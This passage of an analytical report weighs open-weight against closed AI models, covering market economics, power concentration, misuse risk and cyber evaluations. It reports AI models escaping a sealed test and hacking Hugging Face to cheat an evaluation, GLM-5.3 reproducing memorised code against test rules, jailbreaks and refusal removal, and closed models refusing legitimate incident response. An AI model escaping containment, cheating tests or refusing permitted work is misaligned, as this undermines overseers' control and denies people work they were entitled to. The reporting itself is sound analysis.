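The twelvefold figure is wrong because it combines shares from different periods. The 4% comes from Nagle and Yue's data for May to September 2025, when open models handled 20.67% of tokens and earned 4.18% of revenue. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) dates the share of about a third to late 2025. The Open Source Initiative also pairs the 4% with 20% of usage when it cites Mozilla's report. From May to September 2025, closed models earned about six times as much per token as open models (95.82 ÷ 79.33, divided by 4.18 ÷ 20.67).

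The shares cover only tokens that pass through OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market for API access to language models, so "the world's AI work" is also too broad a description. They leave out direct purchases from developers, chatbot subscriptions, and open models that people run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue also did not see what customers paid. They estimated it by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host listed, and got similar results with the median price.

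Usage has changed a great deal since then. The investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports a later snapshot in which open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Open models would now collect about 27% of the revenue if closed models still earned six times as much per token, and about 16% if the ratio had risen to twelve, so the earlier figure of 4% is probably out of date.

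Even the sixfold ratio doesn't mean that customers pay six times as much for the same thing. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work, and that they responded only weakly to price. A bank may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes in a contract, and use a cheap one to sort its email.

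Tokens are also a poor measure of work. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of code to change one, and so use far more tokens than a person asking a chatbot for a recipe. According to Shrivastava, open models led OpenRouter in tokens by June 2026, while closed models still led in requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek became the first open-model developer to lead in requests, ending Google's 51-week lead.

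Part of the price difference pays for services that closed developers usually include, such as security certification and compliance with health privacy rules. Someone who hosts an open model may have to arrange these separately. Another part reflects market power, since nobody else can offer a developer's closed model at a lower price. The data don't show how much each contributes.

Not all the revenue from an open model goes to its developer. In one week of September 2025, customers spent about $76,000 on DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, compared with $2.7 million on Anthropic's. DeepSeek had to share the $76,000 with every other company that hosted its models. When a customer runs the model itself, the developer gets nothing and the money goes to whoever supplies the computers.

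### The savings that customers leave unused

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching from closed to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for a cheaper open model that scored higher on a benchmark. If they found one, they calculated what customers would have paid had they all switched to it. Their clearest example is Qwen 235B, which scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

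Nagle and Yue calculate that switching would have cut total spending by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among several suitable open models. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole 2025 market, which gives their preferred figure of $24.8 billion a year in unused savings. Using other estimates of the market's size, the top of the range is $48.3 billion.

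The calculation assumes that customers on OpenRouter are typical, that benchmarks measure what customers need, and that prices would stay the same. The assumption about benchmarks is the weakest. Open models have weaker results on private tests, so one that wins on a public benchmark may still be worse at a company's real work. Closed developers would probably also cut their prices if most of their customers started to leave, and many customers would then save money by staying with them rather than by switching.

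Some of the savings don't require openness. Nagle and Yue note that customers could often switch to a newer closed model that was both better and cheaper. In November 2025, for instance, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5, less than the $2.00 for the older GPT-4.1. Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would pay if those models disappeared and they had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The total was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market. This is a better estimate of what open models were saving their users directly in 2025, though it leaves out any pressure open models put on closed models' prices.

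The $24.8 billion is therefore best read as the amount customers pay for reasons other than price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue say this need not be irrational. A team that has spent months adapting its prompts to one model would have to redo that work for another. Some customers want a large supplier they can hold responsible, and others are mistaken. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle 2025), written for the Linux Foundation, which Nagle advises as an economist, compares this to the years when executives felt safest buying from Microsoft. The comparison would be stronger with evidence on how many customers hold false beliefs and how many have good reasons to stay.

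### Large companies and open models

Large companies use open models, usually alongside closed ones. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, *Open source technology in the age of AI*, more than half of respondents said their organisations used open source AI in several areas of their technology, and over three-quarters expected to use more. Of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey, 50% used both kinds of model, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones.

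Putting an open model into regular service is harder. Among organisations that had adopted open models, Mozilla found that 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Size makes the difference larger:

| Size of organisation | Closed models in production | Open models in production |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 50 employees | 54% | 53% |
| More than 1,000 employees | 73% | 57% |

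Mozilla concludes that large companies can buy the help they need to use closed models, but cannot yet do the same for open models because the tools and support are not good enough. That fits what developers reported. When Mozilla asked about their difficulties with open models, 27% named infrastructure costs, 24% named maintenance and 17% named poor model performance. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than current users to mention operational problems, but about equally likely to mention cost.

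The payments company Stripe is a popular example of a large firm that benefited from open models. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* says Stripe cut the cost of running models by 73% after moving to open models run on vLLM, a free program for serving models efficiently. But Stripe needed only a third as many chips as before. This suggests that it was already running models on its own hardware and that much of the saving came from better software rather than from leaving an expensive closed supplier.

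Large companies seem to be adding open models for high-volume work where the savings are obvious, while keeping closed models for work where failure would have serious consequences.

### Why openness may not disperse power

Widder, Whittaker and West make the best-known argument that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, in a paper first circulated in 2023 as *Open (For Business)*. They examined what goes into an AI system, including data, labour, computing power and the software frameworks that developers use to build models, and asked which of these a release makes available. They accept that open AI can make systems more transparent and let people reuse and extend them. But someone who downloads a model doesn't get the data centre, the workers who labelled the data, or the money to train the next version. Widder and colleagues also conclude that talk of openness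 often helps large companies increase the concentration of power.

Large companies can gain from openness by giving away one product to sell another. Anyone who uses an open model needs computers to run it. If the model is free, customers have more to spend on computing, and some who couldn't afford AI before now can. A company that rents out computers or sells chips, as Nvidia does, can therefore profit from a free model. Amazon and Microsoft host Chinese open-weight models, so when a customer leaves a closed developer for a cheap open model, the money may go to a company larger than that developer.

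Developers can also gain ideas and staff by releasing models for free. As Elizabeth Seger and colleagues explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), outsiders who improve an open model produce work that its developer can easily add to its own products. These outsiders also learn to use the developer's tools, which makes them convenient hires.

There is some evidence that developers count on such later rewards. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain and lose by releasing models. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must have expected further benefits later. But this doesn't show that they expected to dominate a market, since a small laboratory hoping to build a reputation would also accept losses at first.

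Krikorian thinks that power is moving to the harness, the software around the model that controls what an AI agent can see, remember and do. As models become cheaper and easier to replace, a company can keep its customers by storing their history in a form that no other harness can read, so even customers with an open model could be unable to leave. Owning both the model and the harness also has technical advantages. Shrivastava describes a case in which an independent harness beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the laboratory had adapted its harness to its newest model and overtaken the best outside one.

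Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, shares much of this suspicion but thinks Widder and colleagues overlook part of the economics. Even a partly open model released for selfish reasons lets other firms learn skills and cut their costs. Large developers also compete so fiercely for technological leadership that they may give away more than they would like.

### What happened after the major releases

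If open releases force the whole market to compete, closed developers should lower their prices after a strong open model is released. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, with OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, which cost $15 at the time. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power, because no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This is plausible, but o1 may have cost more to run, and R1's low price doesn't prove that DeepSeek was making a profit.

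R1 and its successors gave customers a cheap option but did not bring every closed model down to their price. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models changed little between May and September 2025, although several strong open models came out around that time. By Du's measure, the quality that a dollar could buy roughly quadrupled during 2024 but rose by only 3.5% the following year. Du also found no steady fall in the price of flagship models. That finding needs caution because Du sorted models partly by price and counted those costing more than $5 as flagships, so a model that became much cheaper could drop out of the group.

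Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Open models contributed to this, especially in 2024, when DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14 and set off a price war. Closed models also contributed, as OpenAI followed with its small GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 and Google later offered Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10.

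Prices can also go up. DeepSeek raised its list prices for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, less than two weeks after it took the lead in requests on OpenRouter. Mozilla calls this the first such increase for an open model. If the new prices are well above the cost of computing, other hosts should undercut them. If no host can, DeepSeek had probably been subsidizing customers by charging less than it cost to run the models, which it could not have done indefinitely.

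The evidence on entry is more favourable to openness. Du estimates that DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market in 18 months, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026. The four largest firms still held 81%, down from about 95%.

Du also uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The market's score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 a year later, so more than nine-tenths of the fall had happened by the quarter in which R1 appeared. OpenAI's loss of share accounts for all of it, and closed rivals probably took much of what OpenAI lost. In Nagle and Yue's data, Anthropic and Google both earned more than OpenAI. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but the 2023 US merger guidelines class markets above 1,800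 as highly concentrated.

Competition among open models looks livelier. Tunguz describes the lead passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and then to a group that included Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. Any of these developers would struggle to exploit customers who can switch models in an afternoon. But several of them are among China's largest companies, and Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data came from a company rather than a university, a charity or an individual.

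Training costs may be less of a barrier than Widder and colleagues imply. Du puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million, and attributes the difference mainly to a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. Such figures usually leave out failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so $5.4 million would not be enough to start a rival to DeepSeek. But the figures do suggest that a well-funded firm can get close to the frontier without spending as much as the leaders.

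Widder and colleagues are right about who can train leading models and who owns the data centres. Their conclusion is less convincing for the market in finished models, where open releases let dozens of hosts compete and gave customers some real alternatives.

### Keeping a few firms or states from controlling AI

Some people support open models because they fear that a few companies or governments will control a technology that everyone depends on. This concern is political, and they would still have it if those companies charged very little. Chatham House has published a strong version of this view, that only decentralised and democratic access can reduce the danger.

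Seger called the dispute a "huge control question" in an interview with the Carnegie Council. Keeping models closed leaves a few large companies in control of them, but publishing the weights may let the wrong people get hold of them. Wendell Wallach, the interviewer, worried that a handful of companies could hold this power for a century. Seger's best counterargument was that a government could more easily identify and regulate three or four companies, but she was not persuaded by it.

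Seger and colleagues' paper separates four things that people mean when they say that openness "democratises" AI:

| What more people would share | How much openness helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | Most | Few have the money, data and chips for frontier work |
| Using AI | Considerably | Most people need a simple product, not a file of weights |
| Profits from AI | Somewhat | Large firms can reuse outsiders' improvements |
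| Decisions about AI | Least | Developers still decide what to build and release |

The political claim depends most on who makes decisions about AI. A company that publishes a model makes a choice that affects everyone, without a public vote. It can also decide not to publish the next one. People who have downloaded the old weights can keep using them, but their independence becomes less valuable as better models appear.

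The largest open models are also hard to use, because a model like Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open source AI also needs public infrastructure, because only a few organisations can supply the computing, further training and oversight that such models need.

Open weights still help people who can't run the model themselves, because they can choose among several hosts. Shrivastava recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days, and customers could do nothing about it. With an open model, a customer whose host had to stop serving it could have moved to a host in another country or to its own servers.

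Public weights that several companies can host protect people from a decision by one developer, and often from a decision by one government. They give much less protection if the hosts all rent from the same few cloud companies, or if one country can deny chips to the others. Those who control the chips could then decide who runs large models, even if the weights are public. Smaller models are harder to control because many firms can run them on a single server, but they are less capable.

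### What openness can do for competition

Open weights are a good way to make existing AI capabilities cheap. They also help customers leave a bad hosting provider and help new firms build applications. They are much less help to a firm that wants to train a frontier model, and they may bring more business to the companies that own the data centres.

Shared computing would help with training. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but doesn't want a few private companies to decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, and rejects "openness at all costs". India offers more modest help. According to Shrivastava, its government has arranged access to 38,231 GPUs at about 40% below market prices. Cheaper chips would let more universities and small firms run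 large open models and train medium-sized ones. A commons meant to match the leading laboratories would need far more money, and would need more with every new generation of models.

Antitrust law deals with conduct that publishing a model's weights can't prevent. For example, a cloud company might charge rival hosts more for chips, favour its own model in its marketplace, or make customers' stored data hard to move. The AI Now Institute has published an argument for combining openness with stronger antitrust enforcement, public computing and conditions on public funding. Under such conditions, a government that paid for a model could require an open licence and public oversight.

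The Manhattan Institute proposes using antitrust law to increase openness. The leading American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute would limit the exemption to laboratories that release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Customers would get a steady supply of models, and hosts could compete to run them. But the exemption would also let the strongest competitors work together, so regulators would have to ensure that cooperation on security didn't lead to agreements on prices or on the quality of the open models.

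## Misuse and defence once weights are public

Open models are cheap partly because many companies can copy and host them. The main safety objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take those copies back. If a model turns out to help people break into computers or make weapons, its developer can't withdraw it from the people using it that way.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and stop it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover possible work on biological weapons partly because its models run on a system it oversees.

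A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these powers, as AISI stresses in its comparison of open and closed models. Anyone can run the model on a private machine, where nobody else sees the requests. The published model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse.

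This difference is smaller in practice. Many people use open models through a host, which can monitor its customers, and people banned from closed models can return under false names, as the alleged distillation campaigns suggest.

A model that answers a dangerous question may still give a useless answer. According to CBS News, the security firm Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. This shows that the safeguards were weak, but not that the instructions would have worked or that they went beyond what a determined person could already find.

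### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
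3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, they found that most studies had skipped some of the steps needed to show added harm. A study might show that a model would describe how to grow a pathogen, but not check whether the same information could be found with a search engine. The evidence of added harm was stronger for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

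The following example uses invented numbers. A developer wants to publish a model that is good at hacking. Criminals would do $100 million of damage a month with it, but they would do $70 million with the tools they already have, so the added misuse is $30 million. Defenders would use the model to prevent $20 million of damage a month that they couldn't otherwise have prevented. In four months another model, equally capable and equally easy to misuse, will be public whatever this developer does. The release therefore matters for four months:

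net added harm = ($30m − $20m) × 4 = $40m

| Invented case | Added misuse per month | Harm averted per month | Months until similar ability is public anyway | Net added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $30m | $20m | 4 | $40m |
| No other developer is close | $30m | $20m | 12 | $120m |
| Defenders had time to prepare | $30m | $45m | 4 | −$60m (a benefit) |
| Small chance of a catastrophe | $1,030m | $20m | 4 | $4,040m |

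In the last case, the release also creates a one-in-10,000 chance each month of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. That adds $1 billion a month in expected harm, far more than defenders save, so the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

It is also easy to misjudge how many months sooner a release gives criminals an ability. A closed model with the same ability doesn't make it available to them if its safeguards work, so the relevant date is when they can get a comparable model without effective safeguards. Developers can also excuse a release by saying that a rival will soon release something similar. If they all do this, each release looks nearly harmless, even though together the releases make the ability available. Twelve releases that each raise total harm by 5% would together raise it by about 80%. Governments therefore have to track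 the total risk as well as the marginal risk of each model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes a comparison of this kind, which OpenAI made before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers assumed that someone would train the model to do harm, so they tried it first. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

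Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is much better than testing only the version a developer plans to release, because it estimates what an attacker could turn the model into. But the testers have to be at least as good at modifying the model as future attackers, who will have better tools and as much time as they like. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have since become far more capable.

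### Government tests in 2026

By the summer of 2026, government testers were finding open models that could carry out parts of a serious attack and seldom refused to. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but retrying a few times got past the refusal. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run against AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

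AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. GLM-5.2 was harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but CAISI warned that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how hard it is to trick.

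The two institutes then examined Kimi K3 together, after Moonshot launched it as a service but before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, achieved it for an average of 20.

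On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

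*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats the ExploitBench result as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That was a reasonable reading of Kimi K3, but it was out of date within weeks, when Z.ai released a model that could build complete exploits.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals.

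Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to selected defenders in April (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*; Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
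| Taking full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero on the second test. So GLM-5.3 could do something that these other open models couldn't, although it failed most of the time.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. The supervisors were professional security researchers, so these sessions are better evidence of how much time an expert could save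 than of what a beginner could do.

GLM-5.3 refused a malicious request when asked directly. It complied 64% of the time with one simple technique and 92% with another, neither of which changed its weights. A version altered to stop refusing complied every time and kept broadly similar scientific abilities. Other people had published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. Neither technique worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, and outsiders can't alter Claude's weights.

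Cost may put off a hobbyist, but probably not a gang that extorts money from companies. Tom's Hardware replied that an attacker would need expensive equipment. It estimated that running the full model takes eight high-end chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent, and that producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes that the server produces only one stream of text, at 100 tokens a second. Servers normally handle many requests at once, which makes each token far cheaper. Tom's Hardware also estimates that the $20.40 exploit used 100 million to 300 million tokens, though on the smaller model. Removing the refusals from that model cost Anthropic about $4,400, but only one person has to pay for this if they share the result.

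Tom's Hardware speculates that closed laboratories may be turning against open models because open models are taking their customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, so the independent results matter.

- CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, as Kumari reports.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
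- The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with many stages. It refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a similar but not identical test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. It had planted flaws in open source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen many of these programs in training, and code it reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model kept doing this in tests that explicitly forbade it. Memory could have helped on ExploitBench too, since Chrome's code is public,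 but it can't fully explain the previously unknown flaws that the model found with Anthropic's researchers.

Together, the tests are convincing evidence that GLM-5.3 has serious hacking abilities and weak safeguards. They establish only part of its marginal risk, because they don't measure how many more attacks have taken place or how many attacks defenders have prevented.

Writing in *Interconnects* in April 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised "misguided open-weight fearmongering" about a future open equivalent of Mythos. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he thought that critics wrongly treated the gap between open and closed models as fixed and forgot that attackers need computing power and software as well as weights. He was right that attackers need more than weights, though they can rent the computing power and software. As for the gap, an open model with results similar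 to those of Mythos on some of Anthropic's tests arrived in less than five months.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has the most serious worst-case outcome, and AI's contribution there has been measured directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the other could use only the internet. This is close to the comparison needed to measure marginal risk, because the internet-only group shows what people could do without the models.

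About 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

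The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if thousands of people tried. It also provides little evidence about how much AI helps someone with a biology degree, or about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Laboratory work requires manual skill that people can't fully learn from text, and that may remain an obstacle for some time. But nobody has shown that it will remain one for people using models that can watch a video of their experiment and correct them.

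### What openness offers the people who defend systems

Supporters of open weights say publishing them can also make people safer. Outside researchers can examine a model's internals, look for hidden faults and test new safeguards without the developer's permission. AISI, which warns about the risks, says some of its safety research needs access to weights.

Some supporters compare open models to Linux, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The comparison works better for finding faults than for repairing them. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can correct the code, and users get the correction with their next update. A fault in a model may be spread across billions of weights, and repairing it may require more training.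 People who want to misuse the model will also keep the unrepaired copy.

A better argument is that defenders need capable models they control. The July 2026 industry letter made this claim in general terms, and an attack that same month provided a concrete example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it hadn't released, found a flaw in the test's sealed environment and got out onto the internet (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). They then broke into Hugging Face to look for secret information "to cheat the evaluation", according to OpenAI.

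The models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. From there they collected passwords and other credentials, reached the main database and read the ExploitGym answer key, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The work took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and investigated the intrusion. The company already used language models to sort through signals from its computers, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the analysis required sending large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator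 from an attacker. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had refused "a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026).

The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Staff used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify traces of the attack, list the credentials the attack had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The log contained stolen credentials, none of which had to leave the company.

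Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found that the attacker had reached some internal datasets, but no sign of tampering with the public models. When it published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role shortly afterwards.

Hugging Face advised others to choose a capable model they could run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company's business depends on open models, which gives it a reason to favour them, but its account of the refusals is specific and Anthropic could easily have disputed it.

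Closed weights did not prevent this attack, since the models that carried it out belonged to OpenAI and one was unreleased. GLM-5.2, a published model without safeguards, was the most useful tool for investigating it. But it was useful partly because it would work with attack code, which it would also have done for a criminal.

Closed developers could fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That wouldn't help a small company that had never applied, and staff would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside supplier during a crisis. But a company without suitable hardware would have had trouble running GLM-5.2 privately. The incident is strong evidence that some defenders need open models, but it doesn't show that such models prevent more attacks than they cause.

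### Where attackers may have the advantage

Amodei answered the industry letter in a statement Anthropic published in late July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that banning American companies from using open weights would do little for security, because legitimate American companies are not the ones likely to misuse them.

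Amodei rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing, making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, rather than a general assumption in either direction.

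The two sides are probably right about different fields, depending on how quickly defenders can turn knowledge of a threat into protection for everyone. If a model finds a flaw in a popular browser, one engineer can write the fix and a billion computers can install it within days. But if a model helps design a virus, knowing how the virus works protects nobody until factories have made a vaccine and nurses have given it to people.

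| Field | What helps defenders | What helps attackers | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with active maintainers | They can search the code first, and one repair protects all who install it | Many users install repairs late | Defenders in the long run, attackers at first |
| Old or neglected devices | Owners can disconnect them | Nobody writes or installs repairs | Attackers |
| Dangerous biology | Laboratory work is difficult | Vaccines and treatments are slow to make and distribute | Attackers, if models make the laboratory work much easier |
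| Fake sexual images | Websites can remove copies | The harm begins as soon as people see the image | Attackers |

For software, it matters a great deal who gets a model first. Defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important programs, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone still had to fix each flaw and install the fix, but the programs' maintainers could start months before GLM-5.3 was public. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. Open weights are therefore safer when defenders have already learned from a closed model what is coming and have used the time to prepare. Even so, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

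In biology, a few months of warning would be worth much less. The novice trial suggests that the need for practical skill still protected people in 2025, which is a reason to doubt that a catastrophe was close, but not to expect that defenders will benefit more than attackers if models remove that need. Amodei's argument is most persuasive here, because one successful attack could do more harm than many years of useful research would prevent.

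### Safer ways to publish a model

Developers can reduce some of these risks without keeping every model closed. The most promising method for biology is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has little harmful knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents that could help someone create a biological threat. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

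Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. A much larger model might work out some of the missing information. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because few people need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, but programmers have to understand security flaws to fix them. Removing everything useful to a hacker would probably make a model a poor programming assistant.

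In modular training, a developer confines what the model learns from dangerous material to a separate set of weights, then deletes those weights before publication. One training run could then produce a full version for approved laboratories and a safer one for everyone else. Anthropic has worked on the idea with AE Studio, and Amodei mentions it as a promising way to make open models safer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did with an older method that suppresses knowledge after training. The model had only 254 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about whether the technique would work on one thousands of times larger. As with filtering, the model could still use whatever documents its user supplied.

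Other researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* mentions a recent study that found no current approach withstands every attack. Partial protection can still be useful if it makes removal difficult, but only until one person succeeds and posts the modified model.

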